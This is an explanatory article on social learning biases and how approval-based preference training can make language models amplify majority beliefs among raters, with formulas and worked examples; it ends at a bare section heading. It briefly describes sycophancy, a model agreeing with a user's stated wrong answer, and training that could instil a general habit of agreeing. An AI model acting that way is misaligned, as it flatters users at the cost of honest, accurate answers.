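# Which social learning biases AI systems acquire when trained on human approval

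## What social learning biases are and how models are trained on approval

Social learning is learning from other people rather than working things out alone. People do it selectively, favouring beliefs that many others hold, that come from someone respected, or that seem to have worked. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how beliefs and practices spread through populations, call these preferences transmission biases. Large language models also learn from people, first from text that people wrote and later from people's judgments of the models' answers. Training on those judgments, called approval training, may pass on some of the human biases, which matters most where a popular belief is false.

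Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. But when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, most say yes because it is a large city with a famous history, according to MIT's 2017 account of research by Drazen Prelec, John McCoy and Sebastian Seung.

Suppose a language model also answers "Philadelphia". It may have learned the error from raters, meaning anyone whose judgement of an answer goes into training. If most of the raters who compared answers to questions like this one believed the capital was Philadelphia and preferred answers that agreed with them, the model would give the wrong capital to anybody who asked. Alternatively, the model may show sycophancy, agreeing with a user who writes "it's Philadelphia, isn't it?" when it would have told a neutral questioner Harrisburg. The prompt may also describe what other people think, for example that eight out of ten earlier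 participants or a professor of geography chose Philadelphia. A model that shifts its answer towards those of other participants shown in the prompt shows conformity to peers.

Raters' shared beliefs, the user's opinion and a reported majority can all lead a model to the same answer, so a single answer can't reveal which influence produced it. An experimenter has to ask the question alone, then with only the user's opinion, then with only the opinions of others. A model that ignores a reported majority may still repeat a mistake that most of its raters shared. The influences can also combine. If raters like answers that agree with them, their approval could train a general habit of agreeing, and the model would then agree with whatever opinion the user gives.

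### Four transmission biases

In *Social Learning Strategies*, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues define social learning as learning made easier by observing or interacting with another individual, or with what that individual has produced. This definition is broad enough to include learning from books and web pages. On their account, a learner can have a transmission bias without being aware of it, and the term doesn't imply any particular mechanism. Researchers can therefore ask whether a language model has such a bias without first settling what goes on inside it.

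Conformist bias is the social learning bias people most often get wrong. It means adopting the majority view with a probability greater than the majority's share. If 70% of a village plants early and a newcomer copies one villager at random, the newcomer plants early with probability 70%. The newcomer is loosely following the crowd but has no conformist bias. A conformist would plant early with a probability above 70%. The literature uses the term inconsistently. *Conformity in mate choice* lists definitions that range from copying the majority, to giving up one's own knowledge when others contradict it (a definition named after the psychologist Solomon Asch), to the strict definition, which requires disproportionate adoption of the majority view.

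Kendal and colleagues cite an experiment in which children preferred to copy a behaviour that three people had each shown once over one that a single person had shown three times. So children attend to how many people do something, not just how often they see it done. But a child who copied one of those four people at random would side with the three 75% of the time, so only a higher rate would establish conformist bias in the strict sense.

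Prestige bias is the tendency to give more weight to sources with high standing. In another study that Kendal and colleagues review, Fijian villagers trusted a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants, although skill at growing yams doesn't guarantee knowledge of medicine. In *Formalising prestige bias*, Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) separate two kinds of prestige cue. The first kind belongs to the person, such as a job title, certain clothes or a confident manner. The second is how others treat the person, such as how much attention they pay. Relying on the second kind makes prestige bias similar to conformity, because the learner follows the crowd in choosing whom to copy.

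Payoff bias means adopting what appears to bring the highest reward. Nakata and colleagues report that in experiments where people could follow either the majority or whoever was doing best, they often preferred to follow success. The word "reward" can mislead when applied to language models, because engineers use it for the score that training increases. In approval training, that score predicts what raters will like, so a model that maximises it looks payoff-biased by construction, whether or not a high score has anything to do with being right.

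Content bias is a preference for a belief or text because of its own features, whoever holds it. People pass on stories about relationships more readily than stories about the weather, and they favour material that provokes disgust. In a language model's answers, the obvious candidates for such features are familiarity and confident wording. Confidence is also a prestige cue when it belongs to a visible person, but in an unsigned answer it makes more sense to count it as content.

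These biases rarely act alone. One study of human adults found nine learning strategies operating at once, and conformity showed up only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of the others. People who only copy their friends can also produce a population-wide pattern that looks like conformity. Similarly, a model's answers may match majority opinion for reasons other than conformity. For example, the same confident phrasing may have swayed each rater separately.

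### From text prediction to approval

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and each stage gives human opinion a different way in.

Training begins by teaching a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. If the writing contains two competing claims, a well-fitted base model gives each a probability roughly in line with how often it appears in that context. This resembles proportional copying, so in principle it adds no conformist bias. The most common claim in the text may also differ from the most common belief among the public, because much of what people write about a subject such as Pennsylvania's capital comes from people who live there or who looked it up.

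The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example answers to example requests and train the model to reproduce them. Of all the stages, this one most resembles a child imitating an adult, because someone shows the model what to do.

Preference training comes next. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. Raters compare answers because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The rater may be a paid worker following long written instructions, or an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up or chooses between two replies in a chat window. Companies differ in whether they train on such clicks or only use them to compare models. A chosen answer is only the one the rater preferred, and sometimes all the options are wrong. Some interfaces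 also let the rater mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduce the mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

A reward model is a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

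The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half of the comparisons. If answer A leads by one point, it should win about 73%, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Developers fit the scores so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or who the rater was.

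Next they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. In symbols, training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best possible solution has a simple form:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β r)

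The "starting" or "base" probability is the model's probability just before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 20 when β is 3. Some papers use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a large β in one paper can correspond to a small one in another. Real training only approximates this solution.

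Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward for a response as the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, with that logarithm divided by β. It then puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices.

The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program tests whether the code runs or the sum is correct, and rewards the model if it passes. Raters' opinions don't affect the reward, at least once somebody has decided what the right answer is. The Philadelphia question could be checked against a list of state capitals, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no such answer key.

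Developers can repeat and interleave these stages; Lambert mentions fourteen rounds of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. They can also use another model to judge the answers. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody outside the companies knows what balance of human and AI feedback goes into the newest models. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers to it, a question he traces to the AI researcher John Schulman. If the same person does both, their preference for being agreed with goes directly into the training data.

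### Whether approval is social learning at all

A rater who prefers the answer "Philadelphia" is judging what the model wrote, not demonstrating how to answer. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book laid much of the formal groundwork for the study of transmission biases, treated learning from reward and punishment as individual learning and contrasted it with cultural learning. On that view, preference training looks more like individual learning, because the model learns from rewards for its own answers rather than by watching someone else.

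*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that this classification overlooks reinforcement that comes from other people. A scolding teaches a child to avoid a poisonous mushroom, with far less harm than eating it would cause. A farmer can object to a learner's bad hoeing as it happens, months before a failed harvest would teach the same lesson less clearly. In both cases, the learner gains the older person's knowledge without copying anyone. The broad definition of Kendal and colleagues covers these cases because it includes interaction.

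The biologists Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro have worked for two decades on what they call assessor teaching, in which parents approve or disapprove of what their children do and the children adjust. The central claim of *The origins of normativity* (Castro and Toro, 2023) is that approval can teach children what not to do, which imitation can't, because a child can't copy an action that the parent avoids. The child also comes to treat approval as evidence that a behavior is good. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* documents this kind of teaching in practice, recording positive and negative feedback as a regular form of teaching among the Aka, foragers of the Congo basin.

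Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024), in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, simulated populations of 100 agents who could learn several behaviours. One was beneficial but hard to recognise as such, because an agent who tried it noticed the benefit only one time in five and otherwise gave it up. Among agents who could only imitate and innovate, this behaviour never got past 0.4 on a complexity scale running to 5. Where parents also approved of what they had found to be good, it reached 5, and average fitness settled at 140.0, compared with 120.3 for agents who could only imitate and innovate. Most of the gain came from guidance about which behaviours to keep, and more accurate copying added little.

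The result depends on some generous assumptions. Children in the simulation always accept their parents' verdict, and parents may fail to notice that a behaviour is good or bad but never mistake one for the other. The same researchers also say that approval can maintain arbitrary customs, such as wearing earrings. An earlier model, in *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour* (Castro and Toro, 2002), gives less favourable results. When the learned behaviour is harmful, approving and disapproving can be the worst of the inherited strategies compared, although it can also still do better than plain imitation.

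Much of this carries over to language models. The rejected answer in each comparison teaches the model what to avoid, which example answers don't do directly. Developers treat the reward model's prediction of approval as a measure of quality, much as the child treats approval. Approval also affects only what the learner already produces. Under the trained-policy formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Raters can make a model that often says "Harrisburg" say it less, but they can't teach the answer to a model that never says it.

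Other parts of the analogy do not carry over, mostly in ways that should worry a developer. Castro and colleagues note that parents can guide a child only on behaviour they have already judged good or bad. A rater has to pick a winner even on subjects they may know nothing about. The child can also learn from its own pleasure or pain, for example if an approved mushroom makes it ill, while the model has only the reward during preference training. And a parent shares the child's interest in a good harvest, whereas a paid rater loses nothing if a stranger later gets the wrong answer about the capital of Pennsylvania.

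The analogy with copying is weakest for conformity. A child can see that three people do a thing one way and one person does it another way. In ordinary preference training, the model receives a score that pools the raters' votes, without a count, names or titles. If a modest majority among raters becomes a near-certain answer from the model, the procedure as a whole is conformist, but the model may not have acquired a rule like "go with the majority". Kendal and colleagues recommend keeping the word "strategy" for the learner's own rule, because many different rules can produce the same pattern in a population. When a prompt describes a majority, the model does have the count and can respond to it directly.

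## When copying the majority leads to the truth

Distinguishing conformist bias from proportional copying requires a quantitative model, and Boyd and Richerson supplied the standard one in the 1980s. Each newcomer to a population looks at three people chosen at random, then adopts one of two variants. If all three have the same variant, the newcomer adopts it. If they split two to one, an unbiased newcomer adopts the majority variant with probability 2/3, and a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3. At D = 0 the newcomer copies in proportion, and at D = 1 the newcomer always adopts the majority variant.

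Averaging over every possible sample of three gives A's share in the next round, p′, from its current share p:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the population has A and negative when less than half does, so the more common variant spreads.

If p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, the newcomer meets three A's 21.6% of the time, two A's 43.2% of the time and one A 28.8% of the time, and adopts A with probability 1, 5/6 and 1/6 respectively. The total probability of adopting A is 0.624, which matches the formula's 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2. A's share therefore rises by only 2.4 points in the first round, but it reaches 65.3%, 68.8%, 72.8% and 77.3% in the next four and about 97% after ten rounds. With D = 0 it would have stayed at 60%, apart from chance.

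The most common variant doesn't need a majority to spread. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) extends the model to any number of variants by replacing the last two factors with the variant's share minus the sum of all the squared shares. If answers A, B and C have 40%, 30% and 30% of a population and D is 0.5, A rises to 41.2% and eventually takes over. Treating B and C as a single "not A" variant would wrongly predict that A shrinks.

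A second formula for conformity uses an exponent, θ:

probability of adopting A = p^θ / (p^θ + (1 − p)^θ)

This raises the odds of A to the power θ. At θ = 1, the learner copies each variant in proportion to how common it is. At θ = 2, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, so a 60% majority attracts 69% of learners. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, which writes the exponent as f, points out that even an exponent of 1.1 eventually drives the more common variant to fixation, where everybody has it. At that exponent, a 60% majority takes about 26 rounds to pass 99%. Training on raters' comparisons can apply the same kind of exponent to the raters' shares.

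### A common yardstick

D and θ are on different scales, but both formulas have a slope at an even split, s, which measures how steeply the chance of adopting A rises as A's share passes 50%. Differentiating the three-person formula gives

dp′/dp = 1 + D[2p(1 − p) − (2p − 1)²]

At p = 1/2 the bracket equals 1/2, so s = 1 + D/2. In the exponent form, the log-odds of adopting A equal θ times the log-odds of A's share. Near an even split, log-odds are proportional to the distance from 50%, so s = θ.

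A D of 0.5 matches a θ of 1.25, and at p = 0.6 both formulas give 0.624. With either formula at these values, if A's share rises from 50% to 51%, the chance of adopting it rises to about 51.25%. The slope s can't go above 1.5 in the three-person model, but it is about 2.7 for someone who polls eleven people and always sides with the majority.

The slope describes behaviour near an even split and can mislead for larger majorities. Suppose a learner has θ = 2 but picks at random one time in ten. Its slope is still 1.8, and it follows a 60% majority 67% of the time. But it follows a 98% majority only 95% of the time, which is less than proportional copying. A learner that ever makes random mistakes fails the strict test when the majority is unanimous, because those mistakes keep its agreement below 100%. A study that tests only lopsided majorities can therefore miss a strong conformist.

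### Why a growing majority doesn't prove conformist bias

*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (Claidière, Bowler and Whiten, 2012) reports an experiment at Edinburgh Zoo in which visitors were invited to answer questions on cards, in writing or with a drawing. The researchers pinned 16 earlier cards above the desk and varied the share of written ones from none to all. The display clearly influenced visitors, but each percentage point increase in the share of written cards on display raised the share of written responses by only about 0.52 points, roughly half the increase expected from proportional copying. Visitors also preferred writing to drawing, so an evenly split display produced 69% written cards.

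On the straight line fitted to these results, a display with 60% writing leads to about 72% writing. An observer who saw only that display would watch a majority grow and might well call it conformist bias. A display with 60% drawings shows otherwise, because it leads to only 38% drawings. A fair test therefore has to put each option in the majority in turn. The researchers predict that if each session's cards supplied the next session's display, writing would climb to roughly 80% even if the first display were all drawings. The team repeated the experiment over 75 sessions in *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (2014), and the response was again largely linear.

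Chance can enlarge a majority too. If a hundred people split between two variants copy one another at random, one variant eventually disappears. A variant that 60 of them start with has a 60% chance of spreading to everyone.

An S-shaped response curve, the usual signature of conformist bias, can also appear without that bias. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated 100 individuals under ten sets of rules. Two sets without conformist bias still produced data that an S-curve fitted better than a straight line. In one, everyone copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Five people are more likely to agree among themselves than a hundred are, so copying them exaggerates the population's majority. In the other, individuals preferred one variant.

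Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, objected that neither rule would produce such curves under reasonable conditions. According to Denton and colleagues, when Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations with arguably more realistic assumptions, the curve disappeared for the preferred variant and was at most slight for the fixed demonstrators. Acerbi and colleagues (2018) accepted some of the nuances but stood by their main finding. The dispute is about inferring a learner's rule from population data. Experimenters can mostly avoid this problem by controlling exactly what each learner sees and checking for prior preferences.

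### When the majority is right

Nothing so far depends on whether A is true. The classic result on that is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose eleven people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

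Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, use the same calculation to explain what conformity does. If 60% of a group holds an answer, a learner who polls eleven people and follows the majority has a 75% chance of adopting that answer, whether it is right or wrong. Conformity therefore makes a group more accurate when most of its members are already right and less accurate when most are wrong.

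Large majorities deserve heavy weight when judges decide independently and do better than chance. If each judge is right 60% of the time, every vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a seven-to-four vote makes the majority about 77% likely to be right, and a unanimous vote of eleven makes it about 99% likely. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) proves that, under these conditions, a stronger consensus is more likely to be correct.

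Independence is the assumption that most often fails. If six of the eleven judges look up the answer in the same guidebook, they all vote the same way, and the other five can't change the result. If the guidebook is right 60% of the time, so is the majority, which makes it no better than one person with the guidebook.

People can also make the same errors without sharing a source, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on two thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of eleven is right about 99% of the time on the ordinary questions and 1% of the time on the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 66%, instead of the 75% it would reach if errors were independent. A million voters would only raise it to 67%. The margin doesn't reveal which majorities are wrong, because a typical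 vote is about nine to two on both kinds of question. The capital of Pennsylvania is one of the misleading questions, and asking more people would only make the wrong answer, "Philadelphia", look safer.

### Copying when the world changes

People who copy each other also don't judge independently, and somebody has to find the answer before others can copy it. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population where some people put effort into working out the best behaviour for themselves, and others copy somebody at random without that effort. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, and the effort of working it out reduces that to 0.8. Suppose also that in one generation out of ten the environment changes and the old behaviour becomes useless.

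The first copier is right 90% of the time without the effort of learning for itself. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. When copiers make up about 56% of the population, they are right only 80% of the time and have lost their advantage. Everyone then averages 0.8, the same as if nobody had ever copied. Copying spreads because it benefits the copier, yet it leaves the population no better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

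The usual solution is to copy selectively. Boyd and Richerson had already found that conformist bias helps where habitats differ. Individual learning makes the best behaviour for each habitat common there, while migrants keep bringing in worse ones, so a newcomer who favours the common behaviour is more likely to adopt the best one. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conformity strong enough to keep out migrants' behaviours would also keep out improvements after the environment changed.

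Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated the evolution of conformist copying in environments that varied over space and time. Individuals first copied others, with a conformist bias whose strength depended on their genes. They then tried to learn the best behaviour from imperfect environmental cues. Some migrated, and selection acted on the results. Selection favoured conformity under a wider range of conditions than it favoured heavy reliance on copying, and strong conformity evolved alongside social learning regardless of how much individuals relied on it.

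Later work is less favourable to conformity. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews models in which conformity does poorly when environments change over time. In one of them, conformity keeps strengthening during stable periods, then blocks the new behaviour that the population needs, and the population heads for extinction. Several models favour moderate conformity that personal information can often override. Henrich and Boyd's result depends heavily on everyone in their simulations also being able to learn from the environment. Without that, there is little to correct a mistaken majority.

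### Following success or standing

Payoff and prestige bias offer another source of correction. A simple way to write both is to give each person i that the learner observes a weight w_i:

probability of adopting A = total weight of people with A / total weight of everyone observed

In proportional copying, a learner gives everyone equal weight, so if six people believe A and four believe B, it adopts A with probability 60%. Under payoff bias, people who seem more successful get more weight, and under prestige bias, people with higher standing do. If one of the B believers is a professor with a weight of 5 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the probability of adopting A falls to 6/14, or 43%. Whether this brings the learner closer to the truth depends on how well success or standing predicts accuracy on the question.

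Learners can also combine payoffs with head counts. In the model of Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, the learner samples n people, of whom n₁ have variant 1, and observes the payoffs b₁ and b₂ of the two variants. When variant 1 is in the majority,

probability of adopting variant 1 = [(n₁ + D)w_n + b₁w_b] / [n w_n + (b₁ + b₂)w_b]

where w_n and w_b are the weights on numbers and payoffs. When variant 1 is in the minority, D changes sign. If everyone sampled has the same variant, the learner adopts it, never having seen the other one's payoff.

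Suppose variant 1 pays 1, variant 2 pays 1.5, both weights are 1 and the learner samples three people. Hong's equation then gives very different outcomes as D increases:

| Conformity (D) | What happens to the worse variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | It settles at 20% of the population |
| 0.5 | It dies out from any starting share below 100% |
| 1 | It takes over if it starts above about 71%, and otherwise dies out |

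Without conformity, payoff bias makes the better variant common but not universal, because some learners still adopt the worse one. Adding moderate conformity makes the better variant universal, but strong conformity can lock in the worse one if enough people already have it. When Hong let the strength of conformity (D) evolve in simulated populations of 1,000 that encountered new variants every ten generations, it generally rose but stayed moderate.

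Hong attributes the difference from Henrich and Boyd's result to how learners find out about payoffs. In the earlier simulations, learners could always learn for themselves, whereas in Hong's they see only the payoffs of variants that somebody in their sample has. They therefore never compare a good variant with the others if it is too rare to appear in their sample.

Payoffs can themselves come from the group, which is the concern of Manning and colleagues. Their first model has payoffs set by the environment. People choose a value on a continuous scale, such as how much to contribute to a public good. They share a prior bias towards one value, u_p, while the environment rewards another, u_f, and people whose values earn more are easier to observe. The population settles at

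u = u_p + (u_f − u_p) × F / (F + R)

where F grows with the number of people each learner observes and with how sharply payoffs fall away from the best value, and R is the strength of the prior bias. If the prior favours 0, the environment favours 10 and F is three times R, the population ends up at 7.5. The value that was popular at the start drops out of the equation. With conformity and no payoff bias, the shared prior alone decides the outcome.

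In their second model, payoffs come from the group, which rewards behaviour that is typical of its members and distinguishes them from other groups. Groups can now keep different customs indefinitely, even customs with no practical value, as long as the shared prior isn't too strong. Which customs a group settles on depends on where it started. Payoff bias works as before, but the payoffs now depend on what other members reward. Raters' approval can be a payoff of this kind.

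### How people respond to majorities

Few experiments have measured the whole response curve in people. Morgan and colleagues ran four experiments with 255 participants, nearly all students at St Andrews. In one, 57 people looked at two shapes for four seconds, judged whether they were the same shape seen from different angles, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the answers of four to twelve others and could change their own.

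Participants' chance of switching followed a conformist S-curve only when they were unsure and many others had answered. Even then, the share disagreeing had to be larger than half before people switched more than proportionally, because they gave extra weight to the judgement they had already formed. When the researchers statistically separated the influence of others' answers from that of the participant's first judgement, the social influence looked conformist, with moderate majorities having an outsized effect. A learner can therefore respond to majorities in a conformist way but not behave like a conformist overall, if its own opinion is strong enough.

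This reluctance was mostly sensible, because confident participants were more often right, so those who switched tended to be the ones who needed to. In a separate task about changes in pitch, participants learned how they and one potential demonstrator ranked. They were more likely to copy high-ranking demonstrators, especially if they were doing badly themselves. This payoff bias favoured accuracy, because high-ranking people tended to have better unaided judgement.

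In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, seventy students in Zurich chose repeatedly between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid more on average. Thirty saw their own noisy payoffs after each choice. The other forty had no basis for a private opinion, because they saw only how many in a group of five from the first thirty had picked each colour.

Of the forty participants, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices matched this, with an estimated D of 0.38. Their fitted chance of choosing red rises from about 25% when two of the five had chosen it to about 75% when three had, an average slope of 2.5. (The slope formula for three role models doesn't apply to groups of five.) When all five agreed, these conformists still occasionally chose the colour nobody had chosen, much as the noisy learner would. The other twelve participants largely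 ignored how many people had chosen each colour. Their estimated D was −0.48, but the model fitted their choices badly.

Following the majority worked well because the people being followed were learning. Over each block of 25 rounds, the share of them choosing the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points. On average, the majority never did worse than chance, so the experiment can't show whether the conformists would have stopped following a majority that was usually wrong.

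Efferson and colleagues also object that much of the famous research on conformity never tests whether people follow a majority more than proportionally. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and many participants went along with it. People who answered alone made almost no mistakes, so the experiments do show social influence. But testing for conformist bias requires comparing how often participants followed the majority with the majority's share, and Asch's participants followed it much less often than proportional copying would predict. Efferson and colleagues don't conclude that the participants were anti-conformist, since they could also see the lines for themselves, which gave them a reason not to copy. But the experiments never put the wrong answer in the minority, so they can't distinguish conformist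 bias from weaker kinds of influence. Claidière and colleagues could find only a handful of experiments on people that had tried to make this distinction. A study that shows a language model only unanimous majorities can't make it either.

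## How training amplifies the majority view among raters

The score used in preference training can make a language model give the majority's answer more often than raters choose it. Suppose 60% of raters believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and every rater who compares "Philadelphia" with "Harrisburg" picks the one he or she believes. The two formulas that describe preference training are enough to calculate how often the trained model will say "Philadelphia".

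### From votes to probabilities

Let p be the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting reward gap is the one at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that share:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 60% majority, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), which is the same as the raters' odds raised to the power β:

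trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^β

If the model starts at 50/50, the starting odds are 1 and the trained share of A is

p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

This is the exponent formula for conformity with θ = β, so the slope at an even split is s = β. At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' shares exactly, which is proportional copying. The model exaggerates the raters' majority when β is above 1 and reduces it when β is below 1.

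Models rarely start at 50/50. If the raters believe mostly the same things as the people who wrote the training text, the model may already say "Philadelphia" 60% of the time before anyone rates it. The starting odds are then also p / (1 − p), and the exponent becomes 1 + β. Any positive optimisation pressure then makes the procedure conformist, because the same majority influences the model through both the training text and the votes.

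| Optimisation pressure (β) | Trained share of a 60% view, from an even start | Trained share when the start mirrors the raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 77% |
| 4 | 84% | 88% |

The figures in the table are the same whether the 60% majority is right or wrong. For a model that starts by matching the raters' split, training at β = 4 raises the share of right answers from 60% to 88% if the majority is right. If the majority is wrong, as on the Philadelphia question, the same training lowers that share from 40% to 12%.

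Training can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it much less accurate on misleading questions, so a developer who measures only overall accuracy would miss the decline. The raters in the earlier jury example are right 80% of the time on two thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the remaining third, which are misleading. A model that mirrors them is right on 60% of all questions. Training at β = 1 raises overall accuracy to about 65% but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 20% to 6%. At β = 4, overall accuracy is nearly 67%, and accuracy on the misleading questions is about 0.1%.

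The reward gap also doesn't depend on how many people voted. A 6-4 vote and a 6,000-4,000 vote both give a gap of ln 1.5, although by Condorcet's theorem the larger vote would be overwhelming evidence that the majority is right if the raters judged independently. Adding raters makes the estimate of p more reliable, but only changing β makes the model more certain.

This deduction assumes that raters vote for what they already believe without looking anything up, that developers have enough votes on the pair to estimate p, and that training reaches its best possible solution.

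Developers must also keep a record of how raters split on each comparison. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many keep only the majority vote and discard the rest as noise before they fit the reward model. A 60% majority then looks unanimous, and the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses has no upper limit. Only early stopping or some other restraint on the reward model keeps the gap finite.

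The derivation also assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently, whereas a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer to every question. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that sharing parameters in this way can reverse even a unanimous preference. The parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may rank one pair of answers the wrong way round, so the majority view on one question may lose because of how people voted on others.

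### When the starting model outweighs the raters

The starting model may usually give a different answer from the one most raters prefer. If it outputs "Harrisburg" 90% of the time and 60% of raters prefer "Philadelphia", training at β = 1 raises the share of "Philadelphia" answers only from 10% to 14%. β must exceed about 5.4 for "Philadelphia" to become the more common answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this dependence on the starting model as a bias of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) itself. They call the extreme case, where the minority answer almost disappears, preference collapse. In one of their examples, the majority is 51% and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which corresponds to an infinite β. The model then gives the majority's answer every time. With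 the same majority and a finite β, a model that starts evenly split needs a β of about 55 to give the majority's answer 90% of the time. At moderate values of β, a lopsided starting model is more likely to cause collapse than a narrow majority.

Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and computed how a small starting model, either Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, divided its probability between them. The split was very often close to 100-0, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This isn't good evidence about opinions. A model multiplies together the probabilities of all the words in a response, so a short response can be vastly more probable than a long one that makes the same point. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the pattern.

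Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability across responses. In theory, the best solution then matches the probabilities implied by the reward model's preferences, which amounts to proportional copying. They had to limit the term to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, because applying it to all responses made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish. The mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, so more than half of it remained in both cases.

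### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, the most popular one doesn't always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate answer.

At the best fit, no small change to an answer's reward improves the predictions, so the answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, answers that win more often must have higher rewards.

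Suppose raters compare "Philadelphia", "Harrisburg" and "Pittsburgh" as answers to "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?", with each pair coming up equally often. Suppose also that 55% of the raters believe the answer is Philadelphia but would choose Harrisburg over Pittsburgh. The other 45% know the answer is Harrisburg and pick at random between the two wrong answers.

| Answer | Against Philadelphia | Against Harrisburg | Against Pittsburgh | Borda count |
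|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | – | 55% | 77.5% | 66% |
| Harrisburg | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Pittsburgh | 22.5% | 0% | – | 11% |

"Harrisburg" gets the highest reward although most raters believe something else. If all three answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained model outputs "Harrisburg" 52% of the time, "Philadelphia" 42% and "Pittsburgh" 6%. If raters had compared only the two leading answers, "Philadelphia" would have won with 55%. Higher pressure amplifies the Borda winner, so raising β to 4 increases "Harrisburg" to about 70%.

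The correct answer, "Harrisburg", wins here because the misinformed raters rank it second. If they had no preference between "Harrisburg" and "Pittsburgh", the Borda count of "Harrisburg" would drop to 59% and "Philadelphia" would come first. Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability, so a correct answer that most people find absurd does badly under it. Critics have long complained, as Halpern and colleagues note, that the rule favours bland options over divisive ones.

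When each comparison is reduced to a majority vote, answers are instead ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. "Philadelphia" wins both of its contests, so discarding the size of each majority puts the popular mistake back in first place.

The result also depends on which candidate answers raters compare. These usually come from a language model, which often produces many wordings of the same answer. If raters see four equally good wordings of "Philadelphia" alongside one "Harrisburg" and one "Pittsburgh", each "Philadelphia" has a Borda count of 56.5% against 56% for "Harrisburg", so the wrong answer leads again even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that standard reward learning has this weakness. This gives answers that are common in the training text another advantage, because a model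 will tend to supply more versions of an answer it produces often.

### Majorities with little at stake

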